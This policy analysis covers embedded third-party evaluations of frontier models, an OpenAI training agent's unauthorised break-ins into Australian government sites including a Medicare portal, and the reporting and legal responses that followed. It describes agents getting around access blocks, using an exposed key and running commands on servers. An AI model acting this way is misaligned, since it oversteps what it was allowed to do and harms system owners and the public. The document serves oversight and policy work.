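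OpenAI split its programme among organisations with different jobs. Apollo will look for signs that models try to undermine the rules and controls meant to restrain them. METR will search for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed, and separately check whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings.

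Transluce, the fourth organisation, will assess whether OpenAI tests models well enough after training. In 2027 it also plans to study how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). That study could be especially useful to host governments, which can already read many test results in system cards but have almost no way of knowing whether a bad result would delay a launch.

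NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of credible partners but concluded that the programme does not meet the pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the accord without mentioning the pledge, and he hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to what Altman originally promised.

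Apollo did secure two protections. OpenAI agreed not to hide information merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. Apollo's four months will probably end around March 2027, so a host country may have to wait until then to see how the terms work in practice.

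Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can decline to renew the arrangement unless a law requires an audit, while a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

### When a borrowed result carries over

Officials who want to rely on somebody else's evaluation should check five things:

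- **Version.** The evaluator tested the model version that the host uses. For a test of safeguards, the filters also have to be the same.
- **Language and use.** The test covered the languages people will use and the job the system will do.
- **Method.** The evaluator published enough about the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring for an outsider to find a weakness in them.
- **Independence.** The developer did not pay for a particular answer, choose the evidence or have the power to block the conclusion.
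- **Permission.** The evaluator may pass the result on, with the name of the model attached.

Officials can take their detailed questions from existing standards. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, and STREAM, which covers the information companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous.

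The first two conditions matter more for some results than for others. If AISI finds that a model can break into a company network, the finding applies wherever people use that model, because its hacking ability doesn't depend on the buyer. A finding about safeguards applies less widely, since filters may differ between products and a jailbreak that fails in English may succeed in Korean. A finding about medical advice may not apply even to a nearby clinic that gives the assistant different instructions, so local staff still have to test the deployed system.

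Bad results also carry over better than good ones. If an assistant misses signs of heavy bleeding in English, a ministry should assume it misses them in Kinyarwanda too until somebody shows otherwise. Success in English is very weak evidence that the assistant would catch them in Kinyarwanda. Similarly, a jailbreak that worked on one version is worth trying on the next.

### An example: METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

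In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on the danger that its models might cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section and published two versions of the review in May. The second version took account of changes Anthropic planned to make.

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR said it did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion. Much of its criticism concerned a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the sample size and to the questions' framing and lack of detail, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

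Suppose the invented health ministry built its maternity assistant on Claude Opus 4.6 and wants to know whether this review is useful.

| Condition | METR's review | Does it hold for the ministry? |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Covers Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models; excludes Claude Mythos Preview | Yes, until the ministry moves to a more capable model |
| Language and use | Concerns catastrophic risk from automated research | Yes for that risk; no for the advice given to patients |
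| Method | Public, with an appendix on how METR did the review | Yes |
| Independence | METR's standard policy is to take no payment for such work, though it accepts free use of models | Mostly |
| Permission | Anyone can read both versions | Yes for the verdict |

The independence entry is "mostly" because METR needs Anthropic's cooperation for future work, and six METR employees have since moved into Anthropic's offices. This is less worrying than usual here because an auditor that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published this verdict, and an official with no training in AI can judge whether a complaint about a survey's sample size is fair.

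METR objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk from Opus 4.6 is low, but its review doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Anthropic's conclusion could still be true, but the ministry can no longer cite the February report as good evidence for it. If the ministry later moves to a more capable model such as Fable 5, it can't use the review to judge that model.

It can still use the review to ask Anthropic whether a later risk report has replaced the survey with better evidence. SecureBio's review of the August report won't settle that, because it covers only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

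## Incident reporting, contracts and law

Even good tests miss things, so a host country also needs to hear quickly when something goes wrong. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI took 12 weeks to tell the government. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since acknowledged that reporting such a breach was voluntary. Australian ministers now want to make reporting compulsory.

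### The Medicare breach

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI was training and evaluating without the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI did not intend to release the model. One of the agent's research tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI meant it to use published statistics, but the agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and got around the blocks there. It ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and wrote some files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

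All this happened during what OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) calls "internal training and evaluation". It did not depend on anyone in Australia using an OpenAI product. Testing ChatGPT as Australians use it would not have revealed the problem, because the problem occurred in a different model that the public couldn't use.

Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

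| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the Medicare statistics portal (early on 19 June in Australia) |
| 11 or 12 August | OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing old training runs after the attack on Hugging Face |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email, almost 36 hours later |
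| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (the government's digital intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney |
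| 10 November | The government accepts the recommendations of a review and announces plans for a regulator |

Australian officials accounted for nine days of the delay. On 19 September a minister's aide texted the agency's head of information security to ask whether he had involved the AI Safety Institute. He had not, because his team had concentrated on confirming and fixing the weakness. The aide suggested telling the institute on the Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

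OpenAI's first report also differed from its later one. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys, and officials repeated this in a briefing for their minister. In its statement on 28 September, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more in the meantime, but the minister had received a reassurance that turned out to be wrong, and her officials had to compare OpenAI's account with their own server logs to find out what the agent had done.

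At the October hearing, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email, Information Age reported. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but had since learned that it was better to share partial information. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman in early September but heard nothing about the breach. Kwon told the inquiry that Altman did not know about it then, though others in the company did.

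### The other sites

OpenAI's agents had also accessed other Australian government sites in ways the company had not intended. They found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve settings and survey statistics. An agent also obtained configuration information and operational logs from a crime mapping tool in New South Wales. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents seem to have obtained only public data. Hundreds of them tried different tactics for almost a week to get more, according to an ABC report cited in Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system*.

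When the government announced the Medicare breach, Marles said the agents' interactions with these three sites appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI's account, published four days later, was more worrying. A government that learns about a breach from the company responsible may well understate it at first without meaning to.

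On 1 October OpenAI told New South Wales about a fifth site, a parks service application with historical data on fires, according to Xinhua's *Australian state reports second OpenAI website breach* (2026). Kwon presented this as an improvement. He told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitored models in training as they worked and had been able to alert the state within 48 hours, according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC. However, OpenAI believed that the agent had entered the application in June, so the 48 hours ran from when the company noticed the entry, more than three months later.

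### Two companies search their own records

OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. The week before the hearing, it said the review was costing more than US$500,000 a day and that its own models were helping to read about 50 petabytes of data. By early October it had informed more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents. Kwon said the company had found no further Australian cases.

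Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no case in which its models had accessed Australian government systems without authorisation. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said the company would report any such case "within a matter of days, or sooner". This is encouraging, and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its agents elsewhere, but nobody outside the company is reported to have checked the search. Orr's statement covered only government systems, so it doesn't rule out incidents at Australian businesses.

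A search of this size depends on software that can recognise a break-in. An agent that uses an exposed key may look much like one that uses a public tool, and OpenAI found the parks service case weeks after identifying the first four. An outside auditor could test the search by planting known break-ins among the transcripts and counting how many the software finds. If it found 18 of 20, the company and the government could estimate that it misses roughly one in ten.

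### What OpenAI had agreed with Canberra

Press accounts of the breach mention no safety agreement between OpenAI and the Australian government. The memorandum Australia published in April was with Anthropic, and it does not require incident reporting. OpenAI did have commercial plans in the country. Like Anthropic, it had agreed to be the main buyer of computing power from a large data centre that was still awaiting official clearance, according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

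Kwon's evidence suggests that any agreement OpenAI may have signed did not settle the matter. He told the inquiry that his colleagues "were trying to come up with a standard to apply", which they probably wouldn't have needed to do if an agreement had given them one. Services Australia had no power to demand the information either. The agency wrote its data breach plans after hackers attacked two large Australian companies in 2022, and acknowledges in them that it can't compel outside firms to share information about a breach that affects credentials it has issued, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

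Criminal law has not filled the gap. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says that the agent broke no current law, which may be too definite, since the government was still considering that question in October. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said, "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking". But hacking offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI says that nobody there intended what the agent did.

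### From a review to a bill

The Australian Parliament's *Final report* (2024), written by a Senate committee, recommended dedicated legislation for high-risk AI that would explicitly include general-purpose models. In 2025 the government dropped its plan for ten mandatory guardrails, according to the Canberra news site Region (2026). It chose to rely on existing regulators, advised by the AI Safety Institute, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*.

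After the Medicare breach, the inquiry's committee, which includes members of both main parties, wrote to Albanese on 12 October with early advice. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, and it wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

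On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its own review. Albanese said these included mandatory reporting by AI companies, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. But the recommendation is only that the government *consider* mandatory reporting with a time limit, and it gives no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. Another recommendation is that officials look at a possible new crime of "failure to prevent", for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

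A ministers' statement on the same day contains the firmer commitment. Under the planned Australian AI Standards, frontier developers would have to disclose rogue behaviour rapidly, allow independent evaluation of their models, and maintain security controls throughout development and deployment. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties", according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The rules would apply to all frontier companies "that wish to operate in Australia". That wording could cover OpenAI's training runs abroad because the company does business in Australia. It might not cover a developer that has no business there, even if that developer's agent broke into the same portal.

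The parliamentary committee has since published its final report, with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that none of them changes the law. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. Until parliament passes it, a developer whose agent enters an Australian website can largely decide whether to tell anyone.

Britain also lacks mandatory incident reporting, despite its much stronger testing institute. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) examined ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including this one. The committee wants a regulator separate from the institute, with power to pause risky training and to delay or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

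### What a reporting duty needs to cover

Experts expected Australia to copy its existing rules, under which firms disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Those rules require the victim to report. In the Medicare case only the developer knew about the intrusion, so a rule for AI agents has to require the developer to report.

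When the deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to tell Canberra by 15 August, nearly four weeks earlier than it did. It would not have shortened the eight weeks before that, when OpenAI had the evidence in its records but hadn't looked. To shorten that period, a law must also require monitoring, as both the ministers and the committee propose.

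A duty to report also needs a definition of an incident that includes models in training. Many safety laws apply from when a product goes on sale, and this model was never sold. The definition shouldn't depend on harm, because the Medicare breach did little damage but the same method might have worked on a more sensitive system.

Developers are understandably reluctant to report early, because an early report may turn out to be wrong and a regulator or court could use it against them. The committee proposes a "limited-use" protection, which would stop regulators from using the information in a compulsory report to impose a penalty. They could still investigate independently and punish what they found. Critics may see this as a way for companies to avoid punishment by confessing. I think it is a good trade for a country that would otherwise learn nothing, provided that the protection covers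 only timely and honest reports.

A deadline doesn't guarantee a prompt report. Australia already requires organisations to notify the privacy regulator of serious data breaches, but a federal audit found that Services Australia had reported 117 of 165 breaches at least 50 days after learning of them. OpenAI took about 30 days to report. The government also needs somewhere to receive reports. A security desk staffed at night would have cut the delay in September by a day and a half, and a standing list of people to call could have cut most of the remaining week.

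### Six clauses for a contract

A government that buys a developer's service doesn't have to wait for parliament, because it can write duties into the contract. The invented health ministry with the maternity assistant might ask for these six (the periods are examples):

| Clause | What the developer agrees to | What it gives the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Version notice | 30 days' notice of a new model version; same-day notice of a change to the filters | Time for midwives to repeat their tests |
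| Test access | The ministry can test the new version before patients use it, and publish the results | Evidence about the version that clinics will use |
| Logs | The ministry gets a full record of questions, answers and tool use | A way to check the developer's account of an incident |
| Incident deadline | A first report within 72 hours of discovery, then weekly updates | Early warning, even if the facts are incomplete |
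| Suspension | The ministry can stop the service at once, and stop paying | A response that doesn't need a court |
| Exit | The old version stays available for six months; the ministry gets its data back in a usable form | Time to move to another supplier |

Filters need a shorter notice period because a developer that discovers a jailbreak should close it immediately. The midwives can test afterwards.

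The incident clause can cover more than the assistant. The ministry could require the developer to report whenever any of its models, including one in training, enters a government system without permission. If OpenAI had accepted such a clause in an Australian contract, it would have had to report the Medicare breach to the government in August. A clause limited to "incidents affecting the service" would not have covered that breach.

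Many governments buy models through a cloud company or a local contractor, so the ministry must require that company to obtain the same promises from the developer. A ministry whose licences are free, like those for Rwanda's educators, has less bargaining power than one that can withhold millions in payments. No clause can make a developer defy its own government. If Washington again orders a company to cut off foreigners, the contract will probably excuse the company, and the ministry will have to rely on its exit terms and paper forms.

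Most public examples are templates. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency and a European network of public buyers have both published model clauses for purchasing AI. These show what a buyer can ask for, but not what a frontier developer will accept. It is hard to find a signed contract with a frontier developer that contains all six clauses, partly because governments often publish the supplier and the price but withhold or redact the terms. A government that obtains good terms could help smaller buyers a great deal by publishing them.

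### What European and Korean law can compel

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest published powers over general-purpose models. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there before offering such a model. The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

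The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For these evaluations it can require the developer to give access to the model, including its source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer for refusing access. None of the memoranda provides for comparable powers.

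South Korea's AI Basic Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, must manage risks throughout the model's life and have a system for responding to safety incidents. A foreign company with no office in Korea must appoint a *domestic representative* if it meets a size threshold, such as a million Korean users a day. This gives officials someone in Korea to deal with, and the law treats the representative's violations as the company's own.

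| | EU AI Act | Korea's AI Basic Act | Australia's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU | Affecting the Korean market or users | Operating in Australia as a frontier company |
| Power | Demand documents, evaluate the model, order its withdrawal | Demand documents, inspect premises, order a company to stop or correct a violation | Independent evaluation and rapid disclosure |
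| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about US$20,000) | "Significant"; no figure yet |
| Use so far | Powers began in August 2026 | Government promised at least a year without fines, to January 2027 | None; no bill yet |

A developer with worldwide turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in Europe and about $20,000 in Korea. Korean officials will have to rely on the company's wish to stay on good terms with them, at least until the National Assembly raises the maximum fine.

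Neither law would clearly have covered the Medicare breach if it had happened in Europe or Korea. The EU Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and it defines a serious incident by grave results such as a death or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further and sets reporting deadlines, including five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. But those reports go to European authorities, so a victim in Australia might still hear nothing. Under the Korean law, it is also unclear whether an agent that copies files from a ministry has affected a "user".

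American state laws are of limited use to foreign governments. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, but it defines those incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. A foreign ministry can't enforce Illinois's law on audits, but its own contract could require the developer to give it a copy of any resulting audit report.

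### Can a small market enforce anything?

Sceptics argue that these powers work only for a market as large as the EU. If a small country where a developer earns $50 million a year threatened it with a European-sized fine of $600 million, the fine would equal 12 years of local revenue. The company, whose money is in California, would rather leave than pay, and the country would lose a service that its clinics and schools may depend on.

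The developer's home government may also object. The US government has already called Australia's plans to make companies responsible for users' safety "censorship", and Australia's ban on social media for under-16s has angered the Trump administration. Henry Fraser, who studies technology law at Queensland University of Technology, thinks the Australian government either doesn't expect a backlash over AI or has decided that voters' worries matter more. A poorer country that relies on American aid or trade might decide differently.

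Developers are more likely to leave a small market if its duties are expensive. A developer might well leave a country that demanded its own full evaluation of every model, but it would be very unlikely to leave over a duty to report incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome a reporting law. Small countries can therefore start by requiring incident reports, notice of new versions and a named local representative, which cost a developer very little.

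Some countries also have leverage that doesn't depend on how many users they have. Both companies need Australian approval for their data centres, which can't be moved abroad to avoid a fine. Governments are also large customers, and Korea is using its purchasing to limit foreign models to a fifth of the usage in one public service. But both companies told the inquiry that Australia would have to change its copyright law to attract data centres and model training, so the government may have to choose between early access to models and stronger protection for Australian writers and musicians.

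Regional law helps countries that have no such leverage. Estonia has about 1.4 million people, a tenth of Rwanda's population, yet the European Commission can demand documents from OpenAI on behalf of Estonia and 26 other countries, while Rwanda has no equivalent. African or South-East Asian governments could agree on a single reporting form, deadline and shared office to receive reports, which would be far easier than writing an AI Act together. The Australian committee suggests a similar way to reduce the work of evaluations, in which companies that train abroad would meet Australian requirements through the network of AI safety institutes.

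A harder problem for countries of any size is detecting when a developer has failed to report a break-in that nobody outside the company has noticed. Server logs may reveal some cases, and evaluators working inside a company may find others. Employees are probably the best source, since people at OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for a month before the Australian government did. The British committee heard from former employees that contracts and financial incentives can discourage staff from raising concerns, and it lists weak protection for whistleblowers among its ten gaps. An Australian reporting law would be easier to enforce if employees in San Francisco could safely tell the Australian government about incidents their company had not reported.
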